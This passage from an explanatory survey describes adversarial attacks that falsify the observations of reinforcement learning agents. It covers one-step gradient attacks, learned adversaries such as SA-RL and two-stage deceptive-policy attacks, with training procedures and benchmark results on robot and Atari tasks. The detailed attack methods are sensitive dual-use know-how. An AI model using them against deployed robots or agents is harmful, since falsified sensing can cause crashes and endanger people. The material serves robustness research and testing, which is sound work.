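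Plain gradient steps cannot start this attack. At o = s the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step to move away from this point.

They derived the attack from a theorem that limits how much value the victim can lose in any state:

loss ≤ 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · (largest absolute reward) · (largest total variation distance)

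The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities, and the theorem uses its maximum over all states and permitted observations. Small changes in behaviour can therefore do only limited harm. Large changes don't necessarily do great harm, since a victim might switch between two equally good routes. The limit is also very loose. At γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no attack can reduce the victim's return by more than 200 times that reward, so the theorem is informative only when the distance is below about 1%.

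Qiaoben and colleagues ran several of these attacks on the same PPO victims:

| Attack | Needed besides the victim's policy | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,861 | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 |
| Random noise | nothing | 5,528 | 2,850 | 4,275 | 5,336 |
| Critic attack | the critic from training | 5,071 | 2,090 | 4,131 | 5,584 |
| MaxDiff | nothing | 1,648 | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 |
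| Robust Sarsa | recorded episodes with rewards | 413 | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 |

The budget was 0.07 on Hopper and 0.15 elsewhere. Robust Sarsa was by far the strongest of these attacks on Ant and HalfCheetah, but it was hardly better than random noise on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues reduced a different Hopper agent to 779, after trying several values of λ and keeping the most damaging critic. Sun and colleagues report the best of 30 critics. A single weak result from Robust Sarsa may therefore only mean that the critic was poor.

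### A counterexample with two decisions

Better critics and more gradient steps would not remove the main weakness of these attacks. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with a two-decision process. The numbers below are for one instance of that process, with γ = 1.

In state S1, action a1 leads to S2 without a reward, while a2 ends the episode with a reward of 6. In S2, both actions end the episode, with a reward of 10 for a1 and 0 for a2. The victim chooses a1 with probability 0.8 in S1 and 0.9 in S2. By falsifying its observations, the attacker can shift these probabilities by at most 0.2 in S1 and 0.5 in S2.

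If p and q are the probabilities of a1 in S1 and S2, the victim's value in S1 is

p · 10q + (1 − p) · 6

Without an attack, S2 is worth 9 and S1 is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. Action a1 is better in both states.

| Adversary | p | q | Victim's value in S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| MinBest or MinQ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Attack only in S2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Optimal | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

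MinBest and MinQ push the victim away from a1 in both states. This works in S2, where it reduces the state's value from 9 to 4. But the victim now does better by stopping in S1 for a reward of 6 than by continuing to S2, and the attack makes it stop more often. In S1, the optimal adversary instead makes the victim even more likely to take a1, the action it already prefers, because a1 leads to S2, where the attack does the most harm.

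An attacker that leaves S1 alone does more damage than one that runs MinQ at every step. Some researchers have designed attacks that act only at chosen moments, mainly to make them harder to notice. Here, acting selectively would also increase the damage, but it still wouldn't be optimal. Qiaoben and colleagues make both points with small grids. In one, the routes to the goal and to the worst outcome start with the same move, so an attack that always discourages the victim's preferred move keeps the victim away from the worst outcome.

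MaxDiff is unpredictable in this example. Under total variation, a shift of 0.2 in S1 counts the same in either direction, so the attack may end at 4.8 or 4.0. The KL divergence, as Zhang and colleagues use it, grows without limit as the probability of an action that the victim sometimes takes approaches zero, so the attack would eliminate a2 in both states and raise the victim's value to 10.

### MinQ as one round of policy improvement

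Comparing MinQ with policy iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process, shows what MinQ leaves out. Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes that policy's values, switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Policy iteration on the attacker's process can start from an adversary that always reports the true state. Under this adversary, the victim's action values are its ordinary ones, Q(s, a). The first round then switches the attacker, in each state, to the observation o that minimises Σₐ π(a | o) Q(s, a). This is MinQ with exact values, so it can never raise the victim's value in any state. MinBest and MaxDiff lack this guarantee.

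An attack that looks one step ahead uses values calculated as if nobody will interfere from the next step onwards, although the attacker will interfere at every step. Qiaoben and colleagues call this assumption "pessimistic" because it underestimates the attacker.

In the example, the attack stops improving after the second round. In that round, the attacker recalculates the values under its own MinQ attack and finds that S2 is now worth 4. In S1, action a1 is therefore worth 4 and a2 is worth 6, so the attacker pushes the victim towards a1 and reaches 4.0. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can keep improving in a similar way, because its value estimates come from episodes in which it is attacking.

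In the example, MinQ's short-sighted values lead it to the wrong choice in S1 only if the reward for stopping there lies between 4, the value of S2 with the attack, and 9, its value without the attack. If the reward were 3, a1 would be the better action with or without the attack, and MinQ would be optimal.

An attacker can therefore optimise one step at a time, provided that the values it uses account for future attacks. The Bellman operator for the optimal adversary does this, taking a separate minimum in each state. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) trains a critic with such values. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the worst action that an attacker might be able to trigger at the next step. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a related setting that the adversary's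 value for an observation is the negative of the victim's worst-case action values, averaged over the victim's response. An attacker with those values needs no separate reinforcement learning. Both papers use worst-case values to train robust agents.

Another option is to assume that the victim will behave as badly as possible from the next step onwards. This works in the example because the worst policy takes a2 in S2, which makes S2 worth nothing, so the attacker correctly pushes towards a1. But the assumption overestimates an attacker with a small budget. If the attacker could shift the probability in S2 by only 0.2, S2 would be worth 7 under attack. Pushing towards a1 in S1 would then give the victim 7.0, while pushing away from it would give 6.6, but the attacker would still push towards a1 because it assumes S2 is worth nothing.

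### What the four lemmas prove

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every solution to its objective is an optimal adversary, for every environment, victim and budget. SA-RL and PA-AD both meet this definition. The term describes only the objective, so a learned attack can still fail if training does not find a solution. A one-step attack can fail even when it solves its objective precisely, because the objective is the wrong one.

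They prove one lemma for each of the four scores:

- For MinBest, there is a process and a victim for which none of the solutions is an optimal adversary.
- For MaxWorst, MinQ and MaxDiff, there are cases in which at least one solution is not optimal.

The lemma about MinBest is stronger than those about the other three attacks, which leave open whether some of the attacks' solutions are optimal. If some are, the attack might find the optimum by luck. One of the proofs for MaxWorst relies on a tie between an optimal solution and a worse one. Suppose a victim makes a single decision between rewards of 10, 5 and 0, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacker can move 0.2 of probability to the worst action. Taking it from the best action leaves the victim with an average reward of 4.5, and taking it from the middle one leaves 5.5. MaxWorst scores both equally.

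For MinQ, the two-decision example proves more than the lemma states, because MinQ has only one solution there and it is not optimal. (Sun and colleagues print the conditions for this process with the two states' labels swapped. The numbers here satisfy the corrected conditions.)

All four lemmas prove that bad cases exist, but they don't show how common those cases are or how much damage is lost in them. Only experiments can answer those questions for Atari games or simulated robots, and they have often found large gaps between one-step and learned attacks.

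### When one step is enough

MinQ with exact values is optimal if the victim's actions do not affect later states, because there is nothing to plan for. It is also optimal if future attacks would not change which observation is worst in each state.

Planning is also unnecessary if a one-step attack already drives the return to its minimum. Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQN agents with MinBest, using ten gradient steps and a budget of one grey level. The score fell from +21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible scores in both games. A learned attack could not do more damage, so tests on these agents at that budget can't show the benefit of planning.

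The score an attack uses can matter more than whether it plans ahead. Venkatesh and colleagues tested an ordinary Q-learning agent on a continuous version of their grid, where the agent has to reach a goal and avoid bombs. Its average return was 4.08 without an attack and 4.06 under a ten-step MinBest attack. MinBest changed the agent's action in 28% of the states it visited, but probably to actions that were almost as good. A MinQ attack that tried 32 observations at each step and kept the worst lowered the return to −20.75. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to −18.12, a difference well within the variation between the ten training runs.

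The same search was much less useful on the pole-balancing task. MinQ lowered the agent's return from 500 to 300, but random noise with the same budget lowered it to 291. One wrong push rarely topples the pole if the agent can correct it afterwards, so the values of the two actions may have been too similar to guide the attack.

A successful one-step attack proves that an agent is vulnerable, but a failed one proves little, because the optimal attack might lower the agent's return further. However, a proof that no permitted observation changes the agent's action in any state it visits shows that no attack can affect the episode. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every action of a specially trained Pong agent, but only for the starting conditions they tested.

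## Learning the perturbation directly

Because the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an attacker. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues used PPO, which they had also used to train the victims. In their attack, SA-RL, a neural network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to the observation. It learns by trial and error which changes most reduce the victim's total reward over an episode.

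### The training loop

The algorithm needs the victim's policy π, the perturbation set B(s), a number of rounds and a number of time steps per round. It starts with an untrained adversary network ν. For any state s, this network gives a probability distribution over offsets Δ, where an offset is a list of numbers as long as the observation. Each time step then runs as follows:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and samples an offset Δ from ν(· | s).
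2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and moves the sum to the nearest point in B(s). Under the maximum norm, this means clipping each coordinate separately: oᵢ = sᵢ + min(ε, max(−ε, Δᵢ)).
3. The victim receives o and samples an action a from π(· | o).
4. The environment pays the reward r and moves to a new true state s′.
5. The algorithm stores s, Δ, −r and s′.

At the end of the round, PPO updates the adversary with the stored steps. The next round uses new steps, because PPO trains a network only on steps collected with its current version.

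Suppose the car from the earlier examples is driving close to the wall on its right, and the budget is 1 metre. The adversary samples an offset of 1.6 metres to the left, which clipping reduces to 1 metre. The car steers right, hits the wall and receives a reward of −10. The algorithm stores a reward of +10 for the adversary, and PPO makes similar offsets more likely near the wall.

Some useful offsets don't reduce the victim's reward at first. An offset may only move the car from the middle of the road to the side, near the wall, where the next false reading can cause a crash. PPO can reinforce these offsets too, because it also trains a value network that estimates how much negated reward the adversary can still expect from each state. States near the wall get high estimates, so an offset that leads there counts as a success.

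The reward formula in Lemma 1 gives the average of −r over the victim's possible actions. The adversary learns from individual samples of −r, which have the same average, so the program does not use the formula and the attacker does not need to know the environment's transition probabilities.

### Why the network outputs an offset

In Lemma 1, the attacker's action is a complete observation. Zhang and colleagues instead have the attacker output an offset from s, because B(s) is usually a small region around s. On Hopper, each of the 11 normalised readings typically varies by about 1 over an episode, while the budget is 0.075. A network that output the whole observation would first have to learn to copy its input to within 0.075. An offset is added to s, so even an untrained adversary shows the victim a permitted observation.

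Clipping also replaces the large penalty that Lemma 1 imposes on observations outside B(s). The adversary cannot produce such observations, so it does not have to learn the limits during training.

A small drawback is that the reward doesn't distinguish between offsets that produce the same observation, such as 0.2 and 2 with a budget of 0.075. If the network's outputs drift far beyond the budget in every coordinate, the adversary produces only observations at the corners of the permitted box, where every reading is wrong by exactly ε. It may then be slow to learn that a smaller error in one reading would do more harm.

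### Learning without the victim's gradients

PPO strengthens or weakens an offset according to its advantage A(s, Δ), which measures how much better the offset turned out than the value network had predicted. Leaving out PPO's limit on the size of each change, the update follows

A(s, Δ) · ∇ log ν(Δ | s)

The gradient is with respect to the adversary's parameters. The clipping, the victim and the environment only affect the number A, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through them. It can run the victim as a black box, and the method would work equally well if the victim were a lookup table or a hand-written program. MinBest, MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa all need gradients through the victim's network or a copy of it.

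The term "black box" understates how much access SA-RL requires, however. The attacker needs a working simulator or long access to the real system, including the true state and the reward at every step, whereas a stolen copy of the network is enough for MaxDiff.

### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because, outside small grids, a neural network only approximates the optimal adversary. The adversary's network has two hidden layers of 64 units, the same size as the victim's, and may be unable to represent the best attack. PPO may also converge to a mediocre attack, or training may end while the attack is still improving.

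The victim's return under SA-RL is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case return, and a better adversary might lower it further. In the 2021 results on Walker2d, SA-RL lowered the average return of a victim with an LSTM to 1,523, while Robust Sarsa, a one-step attack, lowered it to 1,259, so SA-RL had not found the optimal adversary in that case.

### The 2021 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each task, they trained 21 ordinary PPO agents and ranked them by their lowest return under several simpler attacks. They chose the median agent as the victim so that an unusually fragile or robust agent would not skew the result.

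They compared SA-RL with random noise, the critic attack, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa and Snooping. Snooping also works without the victim's gradients. Its attacker records 100 episodes, trains a network to imitate the victim, runs MaxDiff on the imitation, and shows the resulting observations to the real victim.

| Task | Natural return | Critic attack | MaxDiff | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
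| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |

Each number is an average over 50 episodes. The table shows the most damaging of 30 trained versions of Robust Sarsa and the most damaging of between 100 and 200 trained versions of SA-RL.

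SA-RL did the most damage on all four tasks, but its lead over Robust Sarsa varied. The lead was 158 points on Hopper and 250 on Walker2d, where the returns of single episodes had standard deviations of 516 under SA-RL and 654 under Robust Sarsa. Zhang and colleagues chose from several times as many SA-RL adversaries, which may explain part of these two gaps. This explanation is less plausible on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the lead was more than 1,100 points and the returns fell below zero.

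### What a negative return means

Most of the reward in these tasks is for forward speed, so a victim that stands still earns roughly nothing. Robust Sarsa came close to this result, leaving the Ant victim with about 5% of its natural return and the HalfCheetah victim with about 7%. Zhang and colleagues describe these agents as having stopped moving. Images of the agents attacked with SA-RL show them moving backward. The return alone would not prove this, because the tasks also penalize large torques.

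Robust Sarsa's critic helps to explain the difference, because it estimates values as if the victim will run normally from the next step onwards. One step backwards then lowers the victim's total reward very little, so the estimates cannot capture the harm of starting a long retreat. SA-RL's value network learns from episodes in which the retreat continues.

An attacker can do less of this kind of damage on Hopper and Walker2d because an episode ends when the body falls over. The victim keeps the reward it earned before the fall, and the attacker cannot lower its return after that. On Hopper, the victim's return under SA-RL had a standard deviation of only 9, compared with more than 500 without an attack, so the victim probably fell at nearly the same point every time.

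Robust Sarsa was already enough to show that an agent can fail on all four tasks. The extra damage from SA-RL matters when some failures are worse than others. For example, an attacker who can drive a delivery robot backwards into traffic could do more harm than one who can only make it stop in the street.

### Victims with memory

Against victims with an LSTM, Zhang and colleagues used an adversary that also had an LSTM. The adversary cannot read the victim's memory, but it can learn to track roughly what the victim has observed, because it chose the false observations that shaped that memory.

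This adversary was again the strongest attack, except on Walker2d. It reduced the return from 3,060 to 784 on Hopper, from 5,696 to −513 on Ant and from 5,609 to −886 on HalfCheetah. Victims without memory did about as badly, so an LSTM offers little protection when the agent has trained only on true observations. In principle, memory should help an agent detect inconsistent observations, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so.

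Venkatesh and colleagues could show some of their attackers the victim's memory because that memory was a list of at most 25 grid cells. An LSTM's memory is a set of internal activations, which an attacker can read only with access to the victim's network.

### What the attack costs

Training an SA-RL attacker can require an amount of interaction with the environment comparable to what the victim needed. On their continuous grid, Venkatesh and colleagues trained the ordinary Q-learning agents for 80,000 steps and each learned attacker for 40,000. The total grows with each additional adversary a tester trains to find a strong one. In a fast simulator, this mainly adds computing time. On a physical robot, every training episode risks a fall, and the operator may notice the attack long before it works. *SEBA* (2025) reduces the number of queries for image-based victims by training the attacker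 partly in a learned model of the environment.

The attacker also needs the victim's reward or a substitute for it. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) call access to states, actions and rewards "easily satisfied in the real world" in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. That is true for developers who test their own agents, but an outsider may have to guess the reward.

Even a known reward can be hard to learn from. In the pole-balancing task, the victim earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. The negated reward is −1 per step, so until an attacker sees the pole fall, it receives the same reward whatever it does. Venkatesh and colleagues found this signal too sparse and trained a second set of attackers with a substitute:

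|θ| + 0.1|x|

where θ is the angle of the pole and x is the position of the cart. This rewards the attacker for every bit of tilt, well before the pole falls. But it is a different goal. The substitute is never negative, and it stops when the episode ends, so the attacker might earn more by keeping the pole tilted than by toppling it. Against one of the five specially trained agents, the attacker with the substitute reward never ended an episode during its training. The agent's perfect score of 500 under that attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

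A trained adversary is also specific to the victim it was trained against. Another agent trained for the same task may respond differently to the same false observation, in which case what the adversary learned no longer applies. Gradient attacks need no retraining for a new victim, because they compute each perturbation from that victim's network.

Changing the budget also requires retraining the adversary. Clipping an existing adversary's offsets to a smaller ε is easy, but the best strategy may be different at that budget. In the two-decision example, the attacker should push the victim towards S2 if its budget there is large and away from S2 if it is small. An adversary trained for the larger budget would keep sending the victim to S2, where it could no longer do enough damage. Robust Sarsa avoids retraining because its critic describes the victim's ordinary behaviour, so the same critic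 works for every budget.

### Replacing PPO with another learner

PPO discards its data after each round, whereas soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and can keep learning from steps that earlier versions of the network collected. This suits an attacker with a fixed victim, because the victim's response to a given false observation in a given state never changes, so old data remain correct. The SAC adversary trains a critic for its own offsets and follows that critic's gradient, so it still needs no gradients from the victim.

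In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues compared the two versions of SA-RL on the same four tasks and with the same budgets as in 2021. The victims included ordinary agents trained with PPO or SAC.

| Victim | Natural return | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL with PPO | SA-RL with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 | 1,360 | 871 | 2,828 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,895 | 2,140 | 1,961 | 540 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 4,448 | −61 | −128 |
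| Ant, PPO | 5,628 | 1,975 | 511 | 588 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,337 | 3,034 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 | 2,732 | 1,911 | 2,143 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 4,215 | 936 | −51 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | −106 | −725 | −1,953 |

These are averages over 20 episodes, again for the most damaging settings of each learned attack. With PPO as the learner, SA-RL did more damage than Robust Sarsa to all eight victims, which confirms the main 2021 result on newly trained agents. The damage was sometimes less severe than before. The Ant victim trained with PPO still had a return of 511, so a learned adversary does not make every Ant agent run backwards.

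Neither learner was reliably better. The SAC adversary did more damage to five of the eight victims, including the Ant agent whose return fell to −1,953. But the Hopper agent trained with PPO kept a return of 2,828 against the SAC adversary, while the PPO adversary reduced it to 871. A tester who used only SAC would have concluded that this agent was almost immune. The Hopper agent trained with SAC lost little under either adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that SAC's bonus for varied actions makes some agents more robust. That may be right, though a stronger attack might still succeed against them.

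Venkatesh and colleagues trained their attackers with deep Q-learning. This method requires a finite list of actions, so the attackers chose from five false positions on the discrete grid and from 25 offsets, in a 5 × 5 pattern, on the continuous one. The same pattern in Hopper's 11 dimensions would require 5¹¹, or about 49 million, offsets, so such attackers are practical only for very short observations. Results also varied between attackers trained the same way. On the discrete grid, ordinary Q-learning victims had an average return of −612, with a standard deviation of 158 across the averages for three attackers.

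### Giving the learner less to learn

Another way to make training easier is to take the direction of each change from the victim's gradient, as in FGSM. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this in an attack called STAR, where the network learns only which readings to disturb strongly and which weakly. The adversary still trains on the negated reward, with extra terms that make its own choices and the victim's less random.

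They tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, which observe their own posture, joint angles and velocities. The adversary trained for 2,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the victim. STAR reduced Aliengo's average reward per step by 33.9%, from 0.941 to 0.622, while the best gradient attack reduced it by 28.4%. On ANYmal it reduced the reward from 1.141 to 0.714, or 37.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best gradient attack. (The published figures for ANYmal, 45.4% and 38.2%, divide by Aliengo's natural reward by mistake.)

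STAR needs the victim's network, so it loses SA-RL's main practical advantage. Its gradient also always points away from the victim's current action, so the adversary can learn where to push hard but has little control over which way the behaviour changes. In the two-decision example, the best attack makes the victim's preferred action more likely, which STAR could not do. Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared STAR only with random noise and with gradient attacks that do not plan ahead, some using up to 20 gradient steps per observation, so their results do not show whether it can match SA-RL.

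He et al. instead train the adversary on recorded attacks. Their attacker first makes random or gradient-based changes to the victim's observations and stores the states, perturbations, actions and rewards. It then estimates the advantage of each perturbation and trains a transformer, a network that can use information from much earlier in a sequence, to reproduce the victim's actions that followed the most harmful perturbations. Training requires no new episodes, but the method needs gradients through the victim's network. An attacker without access to that network has to train a substitute policy, and the resulting perturbations may not work on the real victim.

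They argue that earlier learned attacks are weak because each perturbation ignores the previous ones. This cannot be the reason when the victim is fixed and memoryless and the attacker can see the true state, because an optimal adversary without memory always exists in that case. Memory could still help if it makes training easier, or if the input omits part of the true state, as a stack of Atari frames may. The reported gain over earlier reward-based attacks is about 3%, so memory can explain only a small improvement.

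## Why direct learning stalls on images, and the first ways round it

SA-RL's network has one output for each number in the observation. Hopper requires 11 outputs per time step, while an Atari victim's stack of four frames requires 28,224, although the victim chooses among at most 18 actions. In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues still described Atari as difficult for training schemes built on SA-RL. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) attributes SA-RL's need for large amounts of data to the adversary's action space being as large as the observation.

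### How little a random change achieves

An untrained SA-RL adversary adds random offsets to the observation. PPO can improve the adversary only by reinforcing offsets that hurt the victim more than others, and when the observation is a large image, almost none of them do.

Consider the victim's margin, the amount by which it prefers its best action to the next best. A small change δ to the image alters the margin by about

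w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

where wᵢ is the margin's sensitivity to pixel i and d is the number of pixels in the stack. A gradient attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so all the terms add up. If every pixel has the same sensitivity w, the margin falls by εwd. With random directions, most terms cancel, and the typical change is only εw√d. The gradient attack is therefore √d times as strong:

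| Observation | Numbers, d | Advantage over random changes, √d |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3.3 |
| Ant | 111 | 10.5 |
| Four Atari frames | 28,224 | 168 |

Deliberate noise has less of an advantage over random noise if the victim is sensitive to only a few pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that changing a linear classifier's output takes about √d times as much random noise as deliberate noise, where d is the number of input dimensions.

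The same cancellation makes it hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose the attacker could measure the margin directly and tried random changes in one state. The effect of a single pixel would be 168 times smaller than the combined effect of the others, so the attacker would need roughly 168², or 28,000, trials to tell which way to move it, though the same trials would work for all the pixels. SA-RL gets much less information than this. It receives only the negated reward, which stays the same unless the victim's action changes, and in Pong the reward is zero until someone wins a point.

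Searching fewer directions would help, but if they are chosen at random, the attacker needs a larger perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions can still fool a linear classifier, but only with a perturbation about ten times as large.

### SA-RL on Atari games

Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL against DQN victims on seven games. They gave it 5 million frames per game, as many as they gave their own attack, PA-AD, and nearly as many as the 6 million the victims had needed to learn the games.

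| Game | Budget ε | Natural return | Random noise | MinBest | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 202 |

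These are averages over 1,000 episodes. SA-RL never lowered the return more than 9% below its level under random noise, while the one-step attack MinBest lowered it substantially in every game. In six further tests on victims trained with A2C, another algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, returns under SA-RL were within 2% of those under random noise.

A larger budget helped only a little. In the game BankHeist, an A2C victim had a natural return of 1,228. With a budget of three grey levels, SA-RL reduced the return to 928, random noise to 1,064 and MinBest to 697.

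In these tests, SA-RL had learned very little after 5 to 10 million frames. Much longer training or a better learner might still succeed, and the researchers who ran the tests were promoting a rival method. However, *SEBA* reports a similar problem on MuJoCo tasks in which the victim acts from camera images. After about 4 million queries, SA-RL was much weaker on these tasks than when the victim acted from lists of numbers.

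Direct learning can also stall when the observation is small. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and the observation has just two numbers. The victim loses 1 per step until it reaches the top, for at most 200 steps. SA-RL reduced the victim's return only to −128, although the lowest possible return is −200. As in the pole-balancing task, the attacker gets the same reward at every step, so it has little to learn from.

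### Sending gradients through the victim

In 2018, before SA-RL, Tretschk and colleagues trained a network that changes all 28,224 numbers in the agent's observation. The training succeeded because each output received its own gradient.

Their perturbation network g takes the true image stack s and outputs a change g(s), which the attacker adds to s before the victim sees it. They treated g and the victim's DQN together as one larger DQN and trained it by ordinary deep Q-learning on the attacker's reward r, keeping the victim's part frozen. The loss for each transition is

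[ r + γ · max Q(s′ + g(s′), a′) − Q(s + g(s), a) ]²

where Q is the victim's network and the maximum is over the next action a′. The gradient of this loss passes back through the victim to its input, where it shows how each pixel should change, and then into g.

This also makes exploration easier, because the combined agent tries out six joystick actions instead of thousands of pixel values.

Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight Pong agents, three published by OpenAI and five they had trained themselves. The attack aimed to make the agents hit the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Without it, the agents did this about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they did it about as often as new agents trained from scratch to do so.

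In the comparison attack, a DQN trained for the attacker's goal chose an action, and FGSM then looked for a perturbation that would make the victim take it. On the five agents the researchers trained, FGSM succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack did about as well as the perturbation network. On the OpenAI agents, which had trained for longer, FGSM succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and the perturbation network did clearly better.

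The perturbation network could make much larger changes than those in the Atari table above. Its ℓ₂ budget, spread evenly over the stack, came to about 0.017 per pixel, or four grey levels. The changes were visible but not enough to hinder a human player. Results became erratic with even larger budgets, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

Training also took tens of millions of frames and required the victim's gradients, although the finished network runs without those gradients. The experiment covered one game and one goal, which was something other than minimising the victim's return. It therefore shows that a learner can control a whole image, but it doesn't measure how close this method comes to the optimal adversary.

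Q-learning may also require more than the attack needs. It trains the frozen victim's outputs to match the values of the attacker's goal, but the attack succeeds as long as the right action scores highest.

### Moving objects instead of pixels

Russo and Proutiere reduced the number of changes the attacker could choose from. A Pong image contains two bats, which move only up and down, and a ball, which moves in two dimensions, so four numbers describe their positions. Their program found the objects by detecting edges. At each step, the attacker could change one of the four numbers by one pixel, for example by drawing a bat slightly higher than it was. That leaves about eight moves, few enough for an ordinary DQN to handle.

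Each of these moves changes something that matters in the game, so even random exploration can alter the victim's behaviour. Over 500 episodes of attack training, the victim's score fell from the maximum to close to the minimum.

The attack changes only the newest frame. It uses whole grey levels, so it would survive conversion to an 8-bit image. But moving an object by one pixel completely changes the pixels at its edges, which would exceed the tiny maximum-norm budgets of most Atari experiments. Russo and Proutiere consider their attack too different from earlier gradient attacks on Pong for a direct comparison.

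The method requires knowing which features matter and how to redraw the image after changing them. This is easy for Pong, but Russo and Proutiere acknowledge in their slides for the 2021 conference version, *Towards Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, that rebuilding an image from its features is not trivial in general. They expect a serious attacker to do this work anyway, whereas Sun and colleagues object that the expertise is often hard to obtain. Even if trained perfectly, such an attacker finds only the best sequence of permitted object moves, and other changes to the image might do more harm.

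For tasks with short observations, Russo and Proutiere trained the perturbation directly with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. They improved its exploration by sometimes mixing the random noise with the gradient that makes the victim's least likely action more likely. On MountainCar, the victim's average return was −103 without an attack and −135 under a gradient attack. It fell to −163 under a DDPG attacker that explored with plain noise, and to −174 under one that also used the gradient. The improvement depended heavily on the settings, and they did not test the idea on images.

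### Imitating the worst policy

Qiaoben and colleagues (2021) split the problem into two stages. In the first, they trained a new agent in the environment with the reward's sign reversed, so that it learned to do as badly as possible. They call its policy, π⁻, "deceptive". This stage doesn't involve the victim or any perturbation, and in an Atari game the new agent only has to choose joystick actions.

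The second stage attacks the victim π. At each step, the attacker looks for the observation that makes the victim behave most like the deceptive policy:

min over o in B(s) of KL( π(· | o), π⁻(· | s) )

This is a standard problem for FGSM or PGD to solve, because the target behaviour is already known. The comparison attack by Tretschk and colleagues had the same structure but a different goal. The attacker handles each observation separately but can still follow a long-term plan, because the deceptive policy has already learned which actions lead to disaster later.

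On Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues trained each deceptive policy for 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims. The table shows results for DQN victims, averaged over five episodes. The two-stage attack took ten gradient steps per observation.

| Game | Natural return | Random noise | Strongest one-step attack tested | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 158 | 14 |
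| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21 | −21 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 80 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 134 | 7 |

The two-stage attack reduced all four returns almost to the minimum, but the one-step attacks also came close, so the benefit of planning is hard to measure at these budgets. Its lead was also smaller against some other victims, such as a PPO agent playing Space Invaders, which had a return of 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under MaxDiff. Qiaoben and colleagues left SA-RL out of the Atari tests because they considered it too inefficient there.

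They compared the two attacks on MuJoCo. The two-stage attack reduced the return further than SA-RL on Ant (−841 compared with −493), Hopper (112 compared with 637) and Walker2d (−30 compared with 880). SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah, where it reduced the return to −658, compared with −315 for the two-stage attack. Since SA-RL's formulation is optimal, its weaker results on the other three tasks must come from imperfect training. A learner can therefore find a stronger attack by solving an easier problem, even if that problem is not quite the right one.

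### When the worst policy is out of reach

The deceptive policy may require actions that no permitted observation can trigger. Suppose a car comes to a fork. The left road leads to its destination, for a reward of 10, but passes a cliff, and driving off the cliff gives a reward of -100. The right road ends in mud, for a reward of -10. The victim normally goes left. Within its budget, the attacker can make the victim take either road, but cannot make it steer off the cliff.

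The worst policy goes left and drives off the cliff. An attacker that imitates this policy lets the victim go left but fails to push it over the edge, so the victim gets the full reward of 10. The optimal adversary sends the victim into the mud, for a return of −10, and even MinQ would do the same. The first stage of the two-stage attack cannot account for the limit because it uses neither the victim nor the budget.

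Partial imitation also causes difficulty because the deceptive agent learns mainly from states that its own bad behaviour leads to. If the victim follows it only some of the time, the victim may reach states that were rare in that training, and there the deceptive agent may choose poor actions.

Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the attacked return can stay above that of the deceptive policy. One of its terms is

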